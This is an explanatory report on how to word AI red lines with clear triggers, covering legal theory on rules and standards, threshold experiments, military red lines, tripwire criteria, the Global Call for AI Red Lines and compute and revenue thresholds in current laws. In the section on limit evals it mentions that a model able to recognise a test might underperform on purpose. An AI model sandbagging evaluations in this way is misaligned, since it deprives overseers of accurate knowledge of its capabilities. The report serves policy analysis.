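# Precision and breadth in AI red lines: how to write commitments with clear triggers

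## What a red line consists of, and why precision competes with breadth

An AI red line is a commitment that someone will not do a stated thing with an AI system, or that a substantial response will follow, once a stated condition holds. Governments write red lines into laws and treaties, and AI companies publish them as policies for their own models. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site supporting the call, distinguishes bans on uses from bans on behaviours. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance binds the people who deploy a system, while a ban on systems that pose as human binds the people who design them, because the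 system has to refuse even when its user insists. Many company commitments promise extra safeguards, or a halt, when a model reaches a certain level of ability, rather than banning anything outright.

The condition is the hardest part of a red line to write. A narrow, measurable condition is easy to check but misses dangers nobody thought to list. A broad one covers more dangers, but people can disagree about whether it has been met.

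This report uses several terms from AI development. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often something dangerous such as breaking into computer networks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare models on one scale. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests, intended uses and limits. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that defines capability thresholds (levels of ability at which the developer must act) and states what follows when a model reaches them.

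### The parts of a red line

The following red line is invented, and short, but complete:

> Any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on training AI models must submit each new model to the National Testing Institute before release and every three months afterwards. If the model completes 20 or more of the Institute's 40 network-intrusion tasks, the company must cut off access within 72 hours of the result for everyone except users the Institute has vetted. Only the Institute may change the tasks or the number, and it must give 90 days' public notice.

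| Part | In the example | What stays open if the drafter leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Bound party | Companies spending over $1 billion a year on training | Whether a subsidiary, or a firm that adapts another firm's model, has to comply |
| Measured quantity | Network-intrusion tasks completed | Which evidence counts |
| Threshold | 20 of 40 | How much ability is too much |
| Measurer and timing | The Institute, before release and every three months | Whether the company may test its own model, or test it once and never again |
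| Response | Access for vetted users only | What the company owes anyone after a bad result |
| Deadline | 72 hours | How long the company may keep selling access meanwhile |
| Power to amend | The Institute, with 90 days' notice | Whether the company may move the line as its model gets close |

The trigger is the observable condition that puts the response into effect, in this case a score of 20 or more on the Institute's test. The threshold is just the number in that condition, 20.

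A drafter can choose whom a red line binds separately from what it measures. The invented text, for example, binds companies and measures models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a statute on frontier AI should focus on large developers, because rules for particular models or uses may fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier development. Its proposal leaves room for other kinds of regulation and does not try to cover narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

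Choosing what to measure is harder. Older industries often set the threshold on risk itself, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly measure capability instead, as a proxy for risk that is easier to observe. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out the context, such as who is likely to attack. For example, a model's score of 20 on the invented test does not show whether hospitals have patched their networks.

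### Precision, breadth and two kinds of error

Precision is the degree to which different people applying the text to the same facts would reach the same answer. Breadth is how much the text covers of the danger it is meant to prevent. The invented line is very precise, since anyone with the score sheet can tell whether a model completed 19 tasks or 20. But a model that completes only 12 could still be very good at talking employees into giving up their passwords. This would be a miss, meaning a dangerous case that the trigger does not catch. The trigger could also catch a harmless case, known as a false alarm, if a model completes 22 tasks because the solutions leaked into its training data but cannot break into anything new. Lawyers call a rule with misses under-inclusive and a rule with false alarms over-inclusive.

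The obvious fix is to broaden the wording: "No company may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious cyberattack." This covers the password thief, but it arguably also covers any capable coding assistant, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether it does.

Better definitions help with this, up to a point. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts "power-seeking", which is hard to test for, with self-replication, where an AI system copies itself without human approval through identifiable actions. The post suggests defining power-seeking more tightly, roughly as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals later. People could still disagree about what counts as "substantially", and, read literally, the definition would cover an AI agent that installs useful software. The post's more practical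 advice is to write two clear boundaries, as the UK nuclear limits do, one for conduct that is definitely acceptable and one for conduct that is definitely not, and to use case studies to shrink the grey area between them.

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 paper by the law professor Colin Diver, divides a rule's precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its readers agree on what its words mean. It is accessible if people can apply it to a concrete case without great effort. It is congruent if its results match what the rulemaker wanted. Transparency is close to precision as described above, and misses and false alarms are failures of congruence.

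His example is the retirement of airline pilots. One rule grounds every pilot at sixty. It is transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some unsafe ones keep flying. Another rule grounds any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident". It is short and matches the rule's purpose, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. A third rule uses tables that combine factors such as age, hours flown, blood pressure and eyesight. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to apply. Adding exceptions brings back the same problem. If the age rule exempts robust sixty-year-olds, someone has to define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is too vague, and a weightlifting test is clear but doesn't measure whether a pilot is safe to fly.

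Diver also proposed measuring the three qualities by giving a sample of the rule's readers some hypothetical cases and recording how often they agree with each other (transparency), how often they agree with the drafter's intended answers (congruence), and how long they take (accessibility). He thought such measures expensive and imperfect, but the expense looks small for a red line that will govern a handful of very large companies.

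For frontier AI the three qualities pull in different directions:

- Transparency matters most, on Diver's account, for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A developer that holds its own test results is in a good position to conceal, which argues for clear numbers.
- Accessibility is a weak spot even for clear numbers. If only the developer has the staff, the computers and the access to run a test, outsiders can understand the threshold perfectly and still be unable to check it.
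- Congruence deserves extra weight where misclassification is very costly, and Diver expects looser wording there. He expects it in licensing too, because a licensing decision predicts future conduct. A verdict on a new model is largely a prediction about what people will do with it.

His framework gives no general answer for AI, and he did not claim one for anything else. The right degree of precision depends on who writes the rule, who enforces it and who must obey it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal advisory body for which he did part of the work, was less guarded and generally favoured precision in agency rules. Wording can also be vague for a reason unrelated to danger. The more people must agree on a text, and the further apart their values, the more they will be drawn to wording that postpones the disagreement. A treaty clause about "unacceptable"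 AI may be vague for this reason.

### Rules and standards

Diver observed that clearer wording can replace errors by the person applying the rule with errors by the person writing it. Economists of law draw a related distinction between rules and standards, based on when their content is set. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) describes a rule as getting its content before people act, and a standard as getting its content afterwards, from whoever applies it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) uses water pollution as the example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to work out which substances qualify.

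The rule costs more to write than the standard because somebody has to study the substances first, but it saves every firm and court from having to do some of that study themselves. The extra writing cost is paid once and the saving recurs, so rules are worth the money when cases are frequent. If a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $50,000 of study and argument at each application (both figures are invented), it pays for itself after 40 applications. Kaplow would write a rule for how dry cleaners may dispose of their fluids, because there are so many dry cleaners, and leave rarely used chemicals to a standard.

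Counting frontier models understates how often a red line is applied. These models look like the rare chemicals, since few companies train them and each new one differs from the last, but Kaplow measures frequency by how often people have to decide what the law requires of them, and formal disputes are a small part of that. A developer's staff may consult a red line at every stage of training, at every internal test and before every release. They also behave differently when they know beforehand what it requires. A company about to spend a billion dollars on a training run can plan around a numerical threshold, but under a standard it has to guess, and some companies will guess in their own favour.

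Two of Kaplow's side remarks matter for AI. The first is that detail is a separate question from timing, and judgements under a standard are less thorough in practice than people tend to assume, because the judge has limited time. A tax code draws far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a fair tax payment was. Similarly, three people applying a broad duty in the week before a launch may consider fewer factors than a good checklist would cover. The second remark is that each published decision turns part of a standard into a rule, so the standard becomes clearer with use. With few AI models there are few decisions, and those a developer makes privately add no precedent.

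Kaplow's account also has a court or an agency as the judge. The judge of an AI commitment is often the party it binds, which can reverse the comparison.

### What happens when the developer judges itself

In an example with invented figures, 4 of 100 models are dangerous. A miss does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 1.

| Wording and judge | Dangerous models missed | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Cost of applying | Total |
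|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow line | 1 | 50 | 7 | 0 | 57 |
| Broad standard, outside judge | 0.4 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Broad standard, developer as judge | 1.2 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

Suppose there are four dangerous models, and a red line is scored by adding 50 points for each dangerous model it misses and 1 point for each harmless model it wrongly catches, so a lower score is better. A narrow line that misses one dangerous model and wrongly catches seven harmless ones scores 57. A broad standard applied by an outside judge who misses 10 percent of the dangerous models (0.4 of a model on average) and wrongly catches 20 harmless ones scores 50, including 10 points for employing the judge. If the developer does the judging instead and misses 30 percent, with the other figures unchanged, the same standard scores 90. The broad standard beats the narrow line only if its judge misses fewer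 than 13.5 percent of the dangerous models.

The comparison is unfavorable to the self-judging developer in two ways. It leaves out the cost of writing the narrow line, which would have to reach 33 to cancel that line's advantage. It also assumes that a lenient developer still raises 20 false alarms, but removing all of them would only lower the self-judged standard's cost to 70, compared with 57 for the narrow line. Higher stakes would not help the self-judged standard either, because it misses more dangerous models than the narrow line does.

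The 30 percent is an assumption, but there is reason to expect a gap. Suppose a miss does society fifty times as much harm as a false alarm. The developer bears all the harm of a false alarm, because a delayed release loses it revenue, but only a fiftieth of the harm of a miss, because most of the victims are other people. The two errors are then equally bad for the developer, so it gains by holding back a model only when it thinks the model is more likely dangerous than not. Society gains once the chance of danger passes 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A developer could therefore report its probabilities honestly and still release models that an outside judge would stop.

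In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles for frontier AI and moving towards rules over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they call for close oversight by regulators and third parties, and urge that regulators' capacity be built up. In the invented figures, they are aiming for the total of 50, but a legislature that adopts the principles and never funds the overseers could end up at 90.

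If the narrow line is badly drawn and misses two of the four dangerous models instead of one, its total rises to 107, which is worse than even the total for relying on the developer's own judgement.

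## What makes a trigger good

A clear trigger takes more work to write than a vague one. Some of the best evidence that this work can be worthwhile comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which groups of players could avoid a catastrophe only by working together. The groups mostly succeeded when they knew where the danger began.

### Cooperation when people know the danger point

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own,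 but neither was binding. The researchers did not tell the students that the game was about the climate.

Some groups knew all these figures. Others knew only a range for the loss, the threshold, or both, and a computerised wheel picked the true figure after they had bought their chips.

| What players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought | Players who bought less than they pledged |
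|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Only four of the twenty groups that did not know the threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of escaping. The best chance among them was one in five, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than players who did, but then bought about half as many chips.

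Suppose ten players know that the threshold is 150 chips, and nine of them are about to buy 15 each. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and save that player €15, so buying them is an easy decision. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The group can be sure of safety only at 200 chips, and near that total each further chip costs its buyer €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer gets back only 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the fixed amount every chip pays each player. The buyer would therefore rather keep the euro, even though the ten players together would gain €2 from the chip.

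*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then calculates how uncertain the threshold can be before a group stops cooperating. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by W. With the 5 cents added, the chip repays its €1 cost only if W is below about 15.8. The model therefore predicts cooperation when the threshold lies between 145 and 155, and none when it lies between 140 and 160.

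Real groups behaved much like that. With the range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten bought enough chips to be certain of escaping, and the other six gave themselves at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. With 140 to 160, no group escaped. The share of players who kept their pledges was 98 percent with a known threshold, 80 percent with the narrowest range, 55 percent with the next, and 18 percent with the widest. The study's 500 students probably include 200 from the 2012 study, because the two studies' results for the known threshold and the widest range match.

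Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. That may be partly because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was bigger than the €6 it cost a player to help prevent it.

### How far this applies to AI

In the game, crossing the threshold caused the loss directly, with no need for enforcement. An AI red line, by contrast, is a level that people choose. No one knows how capable a model must be before a catastrophe becomes likely, and that remains unknown even if a law sets the line at "20 of 40 tasks".

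Climate policy has the same problem. The Paris Agreement names two limits, well below 2°C and ideally 1.5°C. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) attributes the use of two limits to deep uncertainty about where dangerous warming starts. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that talk of tipping points leads people to confuse limits set by policy with properties of the climate. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a model just under the line as safe, or by crossing the line without incident and concluding that the danger was imaginary.

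So precise wording alone will not produce the cooperation seen in the first two rows of the table. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that negotiators who cannot locate the natural threshold create the incentive some other way, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries outside it. Once crossing a written line brings a penalty, a developer's incentive depends on where that line is, which a drafter can make very clear. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment tested a man-made line with a penalty attached, but I would expect such a line to deter developers better than a number alone.

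AI also differs from the game in that a single developer could do the damage alone by releasing a dangerous model, however careful its competitors are. In the game, the players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. Even so, the two groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one member of each bought far fewer chips than promised.

A broad statement that advanced AI is dangerous may well produce some restraint, though possibly too little. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. In some other models of public goods, uncertainty can even raise contributions if the good is valuable enough.

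### How rivals exploit a military red line

Unlike the students, governments in a crisis have reason to search the rules for loopholes. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) studies how they do this. A fait accompli is a gain that one state simply takes, leaving the other to accept it or fight. Altman argues that a state facing a red line often looks for ways to take as much as possible without crossing it. In 1948, for example, the Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin without firing on anyone, and the Western powers replied with an airlift that the Soviets could have stopped only by attacking aircraft.

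Altman identifies four weaknesses that invite this. They are easy to see in the invented red line from earlier, under which a company must restrict access to a model that completes 20 of 40 network-intrusion tasks:

- The line may be arbitrary. Nothing obvious separates 20 tasks from 21, so each small step past the number looks too minor to fight over.
- It may be imprecise, for example if the text does not settle whether a task counts when a tester gave the model a hint.
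- It may be incomplete. A model that talks employees out of their passwords never has to complete an intrusion task.
- It may be unverifiable, as it would be if the company ran the test and kept the score to itself.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows the second weakness. President Kennedy had warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet government maintained that the weapons it sent were defensive.

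Altman also collected data on every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a grey area, meaning an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. That share is strikingly high, since most territory is probably not grey. But some of these places may also have been small and poorly defended, which would have attracted a land grab even if their ownership had been clear.

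The fait accompli is the part of this that carries over best to AI. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people download copies, and no regulator can get them all back. The regulator can only accept the release or punish it afterwards. A company that wants to publish will therefore look for a reading of the rule that allows it, and its lawyers only have to make that reading look defensible until the weights are out.

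The relationship between the two sides carries over worst from military red lines to AI. A government declares a military red line to stop somebody else, whereas a company with a safety framework writes the line for itself and profits if it is loose. The company can leave grey areas in the draft instead of having to look for them later. A company facing a fine also has nothing like the fear of war that restrains both governments in a crisis.

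Altman finds that, in the eleven red lines of the Cuban crisis, leaders often made the demand clear and left the punishment vague. His work therefore does not imply that every part of a red line should be equally exact. A government might have good reasons to leave the punishment vague, but a company making promises about its own conduct does not, because a vague punishment for itself is easy to forget.

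Clear wording has limits even against an enemy. In its 2018 slides on faits accomplis, the US research firm NSI calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, which are troops placed so that an attacker would have to fight them. It cites West Berlin as the precedent. The troops there mattered because an attack on them would have made it very hard for their governments to do nothing.

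### Two published lists of criteria

AI writers use "tripwire" in another sense. For Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, it is a capability that calls for strong and perhaps costly precautions once a model has it. His tripwires fit promises of the form "if a model can do X, precautions Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if they are not. He gives five criteria:

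1. A model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces, by a plausible route.
2. Reducing the risk would be difficult. If a cheap fix exists, developers can apply it now and don't need a conditional promise. His examples of difficult precautions include protecting a model's weights from determined thieves.
3. Without those precautions the damage could be enormous. He looks for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in total damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
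4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
5. A model might have the capability fairly soon.

The damage figures are meant to account for how society would respond. AI that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents and prevent most later losses. Karnofsky acknowledges that such estimates involve a lot of judgement, and that in late 2024 nobody had published an in-depth analysis of the threats behind most of his tripwires.

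Limit evals are the most useful idea in his paper. In late 2024, Google's framework had a threshold for models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance". Developers tested for these abilities with relatively easy tasks, such as answering questions about biology and chemistry. That worked while models failed, since a model that can't answer the questions can't guide anyone through making a weapon. Once models pass, testers can learn little from a phrase like "meaningfully improved" about what to try next.

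In Karnofsky's example of a limit eval, the model walks an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Few developers would want to run such a test every month, but they can design tests around it that are easier to run. If one of these tests covers something the full task requires, failing it is evidence that the model would fail the full task too. Passing it means only that the developer needs a harder test. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

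This reasoning holds only if the simpler test measures an ability the model needs to pass the limit eval. Suppose the limit eval is to break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network, and the simpler test is to find a flaw in one program. A model could fail the simpler test and still get into the network by persuading a receptionist to read out a password. The reasoning also assumes that the model is trying its best, which a developer cannot take for granted if the model can recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

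The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of the forum's council on the future of AI, focuses on conduct rather than capability. Its criteria are clarity, meaning the behaviour is well defined and measurable; obvious unacceptability, meaning violations do severe harm and clearly breach social norms; and universality, meaning the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times. It also says that compliance should require more than a simple filter on what a model writes.

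The article then lists nine possible lines and concedes that several fail its own criteria. Whether a model has given effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law differs between countries, and so do the groups that discrimination law protects. The article does not recommend that governments adopt all nine, which is sensible given how uneven the list is.

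### A combined checklist

Karnofsky's list doesn't include whether other countries would accept a tripwire, and the World Economic Forum article's list doesn't include whether a danger is close. Neither list directly addresses whether a developer could get round the wording. The questions below draw on both lists and the weaknesses Altman describes, and the last column applies them to the invented intrusion red line.

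| Question for the draft | Source | The 20-of-40 intrusion line |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a plausible route to very serious harm? | Karnofsky, World Economic Forum | Yes, though the text never states it |
| Would different readers reach the same answer? | World Economic Forum | Yes |
| Could a test settle the matter, and could an outsider run it? | Karnofsky, Altman | Yes, the Institute runs it |
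| Does it cover the obvious ways round? | Altman | No, a model can steal passwords instead |
| Could a model meet it soon, but before doing the harm? | Karnofsky, with the second half added | Depends on how hard the tasks are |
| Would the precautions be costly or slow to prepare? | Karnofsky, World Economic Forum | Yes, the company loses customers |
| Would other countries apply it in the same way? | World Economic Forum | No, it relies on one country's Institute |

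The question about burdensome precautions matters only for conditional promises, because a plain ban is better if it is easy to obey. The questions leave out arbitrariness, the remaining weakness Altman describes, because almost every number in an AI threshold would be arbitrary.

No draft is likely to do well on every row, because some of the questions conflict, most often those about universality and measurability. Nearly every government would agree that AI must not help anyone build a biological weapon, but they have no common way of measuring "help". A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but the test's owner must either publish the tasks, which lets developers train on them, or keep them secret, which leaves other countries to trust its results. Governments may be especially reluctant to share a realistic test of weapon-making. The score also goes out of date as hospitals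 and banks improve their defences, so it is not universal over time either.

A trigger that fires early is less likely to mark something obviously unacceptable. If it fires before any harm has happened, it will usually fire on an ability that also has good uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also help the hospital fix them. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. That caution was reasonable on the evidence at the time, but a ban on anything more capable would look like a serious mistake today. Waiting until everyone agrees that an ability is intolerable avoids such false alarms, but that agreement may come only after a catastrophe.

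When a trigger can't be both measurable and universally accepted, I would usually choose measurability. One country can start using a measurable test next year and others can copy it, but a universally accepted phrase that can't be tested may never stop anything. The exception is a danger that a developer abroad could cause just as easily. A national red line doesn't bind that developer, so other countries have to join before it achieves much, and the drafter may have to accept a cruder test to get them to join.

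### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines. It described the dangers but did not name any particular red line. The organisers gave eight examples in a separate list of frequently asked questions.

Two of the eight do fairly well on the checklist. One would ban AI systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. Anyone can test for that with a conversation, although the typical harm is far below Karnofsky's damage figures. The other would forbid governments to give an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The harm could hardly be greater, and the United States and China have already accepted the principle. But compliance is hard to check because outsiders can't inspect nuclear command systems. An officer who approves whatever the machine recommends would also comply with the wording.

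Each of the other examples depends on a phrase that the organisers left undefined. The one on autonomous weapons requires "meaningful human control". The surveillance example does not specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". A ban on releasing AI that can attack infrastructure applies only to "uncontrolled" release. Another forbids systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction, which arguably includes a good search engine. A ban on self-replication would be fairly testable if it did not also cover systems that "significantly" improve themselves. The last would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them, but a shutdown drill while the system is still under control may be weak evidence of whether they could.

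#### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this problem in an exchange with one of the organisers. He takes a red line to mean a clear, identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when someone crosses it, and he thought almost none of the examples had such a threshold. He said that existing models arguably already fit the example on weapons of mass destruction, and that governments were already using AI for mass surveillance. On self-replication, models kept improving at the relevant tests, with no natural point at which to stop them. In his view, calling for red lines without specifying thresholds came close to calling for good AI governance, which hardly anyone opposes.

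To make the point, he wrote three red lines himself. One would ban AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population. Another would ban systems that communicate anything inaccurate or that people use for propaganda, and a third would ban developing systems that take water from nearby communities with a shortage. He called all three terrible and expected the organisers to oppose them, but he saw no difference in form between them and the official examples. He concluded that the organisers really supported a narrower set of policies that they had not spelled out, and that people who had signed with very different policies in mind would fall out later.

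Habryka is right about the triggers, but his parodies are less damaging than he suggests, because they fail in different ways. The misinformation line would apply to every existing language model, since all of them make mistakes. The jobs line is as vague as "mass surveillance". The water line is the most measurable of the three, because a utility can meter what a data centre uses. Its weakness is that the harm is local and can often be fixed by building elsewhere. The official examples mostly concern much graver harms, such as nuclear war and engineered disease. So the checklist separates the parodies from most of the real examples by severity, but it does not supply triggers.

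#### Segerie's replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped organise the call, answered that naming a specific line would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team could not agree on wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The exact text, he said, had to come from a dedicated negotiation.

This is a believable account of campaigning. The call went on to collect more than 300 prominent signatories, and a long argument about the definition of self-replication would probably have put many of them off. But the reply also supports a good deal of Habryka's argument. If specific wording would have driven signatories away, their signatures are evidence that they want governments to negotiate, but only weak evidence that they agree on what to forbid. A government could fairly cite the call as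 a reason to open talks, but not as support for any particular threshold.

Segerie replied that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. He pointed to the numerical risk limits in nuclear power and aviation. He said nobody can prove that such a number shouldn't have one more zero or one fewer, and that having a limit is what matters. He also suggested a more specific threshold, taken from OpenAI's existing one for automated AI research.

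He is right about the number, but his comparison assumes that someone can measure the risk being limited. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it into smaller failures and assigning each a probability. That method works only if engineers can list in advance how a reactor might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers broadly can do this for reactors and aircraft, but that nobody can yet do it for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings. If two competent teams estimated a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe, one might say 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000. Whether the model exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000 would then depend on which team made the estimate.

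Segerie's argument works much better for quantities that people can measure, such as a test score. A threshold of 20 tasks out of 40 is as arbitrary as a speed limit, and could be just as enforceable. Altman's warning about arbitrary lines matters more when each response needs a new political decision, because ministers will then ask whether one extra task is worth a confrontation, a question that an agency required to act at 20 doesn't face. Altman's data also contain only a few cases of a state taking territory in repeated small slices, so such gradual erosion may be rarer than people fear, at least for land.

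Segerie added that a treaty need not contain the technical detail, since an expert body could supply it and keep it up to date. That would help with self-replication, where specialists could agree on a test. It would help much less with mass surveillance, because the acceptable limit is a political question, and a committee of engineers would have to argue over it in the diplomats' place.

#### The end-of-2026 deadline

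In early October 2026, the deadline is still almost three months away, but the campaign's follow-up gives little reason to expect a binding agreement by then. On 4 December 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit that helped launch the call, brought 76 experts from 16 countries together in London to discuss how red lines could be defined and enforced. The experts included people from governments, AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was not the most practical way forward. They expected most governments to avoid binding international limits while competing over AI. They preferred to put red lines into government purchasing rules, financing terms and regulations for particular industries, and to write model laws that countries could adapt.

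Participants in the discussion also faced Habryka's problem. They observed that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and that the process is continuous, so any limit on it would look arbitrary and provoke a fight. They could not easily say what should count as "material" manipulation. They suggested thresholds that would automatically tighten restrictions as models became more capable, but these were "yet to be defined". The discussion shows what well-placed people expected in late 2025, and governments may have moved since. But less than 13 months before the deadline, the people closest to the campaign were still working out what the lines should be.

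## Choosing what to measure: compute, company size, capability, harm or behaviour

Legislators have got further than the experts in London, mainly by using indirect measures of the danger. Laws in Europe and the United States use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, or its developer's revenue. Other texts use more direct measures, such as what a model can do, how much harm it could cause or how it behaves. In general, the more direct measures can only be known later and are harder for outsiders to check.

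### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) used on each token, times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

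The main advantage of compute is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts. The table shows three thresholds, spaced a factor of ten apart. The last column assumes 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Line | Source | What follows above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2025 | Nobody may train the model | 3 days |
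| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer has duties to publish safety information and report incidents | 9 to 10 months |

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

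Outsiders can check compute better than most facts about a model, because large training runs need chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that would inspect any project above a certain capability or compute threshold, and suggested that tracking compute and energy use could make this workable.

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above the EU line, from 12 developers. Far fewer had passed 10^26. Both counts are certainly higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU line by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier. A line set at one tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, about 14 to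 16 new models a year on the same forecast. To apply it, however, a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

Compute has also become a less reliable measure of capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it above the EU line. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of that compute and is well below the line, yet it did better than Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

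Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier and was less capable on most tests. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, which teaches an already trained model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so the drop may have been temporary, but a compute threshold would still misclassify models released during it.

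How much these errors matter depends on what crossing the line triggers. If it triggers testing and paperwork, a false alarm takes up some staff time at a rich company. MIRI's line would have made DeepSeek-V3 illegal, although nobody has shown that it could cause a catastrophe. MIRI accepts such errors in return for a wide safety margin. A drafter who is less worried than MIRI should probably not base a ban on a compute figure alone.

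### Company size

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois SB 315 uses the same revenue figure. New York's legislature originally set a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, but the amended RAISE Act follows SB 53 and uses revenue.

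Revenue is easy to check because accountants and tax authorities already do so, but it is a slow measure. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2026 doesn't become a large developer under SB 53 until January 2027, and it could release several models before then. The test also misses a company that spends heavily and sells nothing. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without a product on the market. A spending test, like the one in the earlier invented red line, would be more likely to catch such a company.

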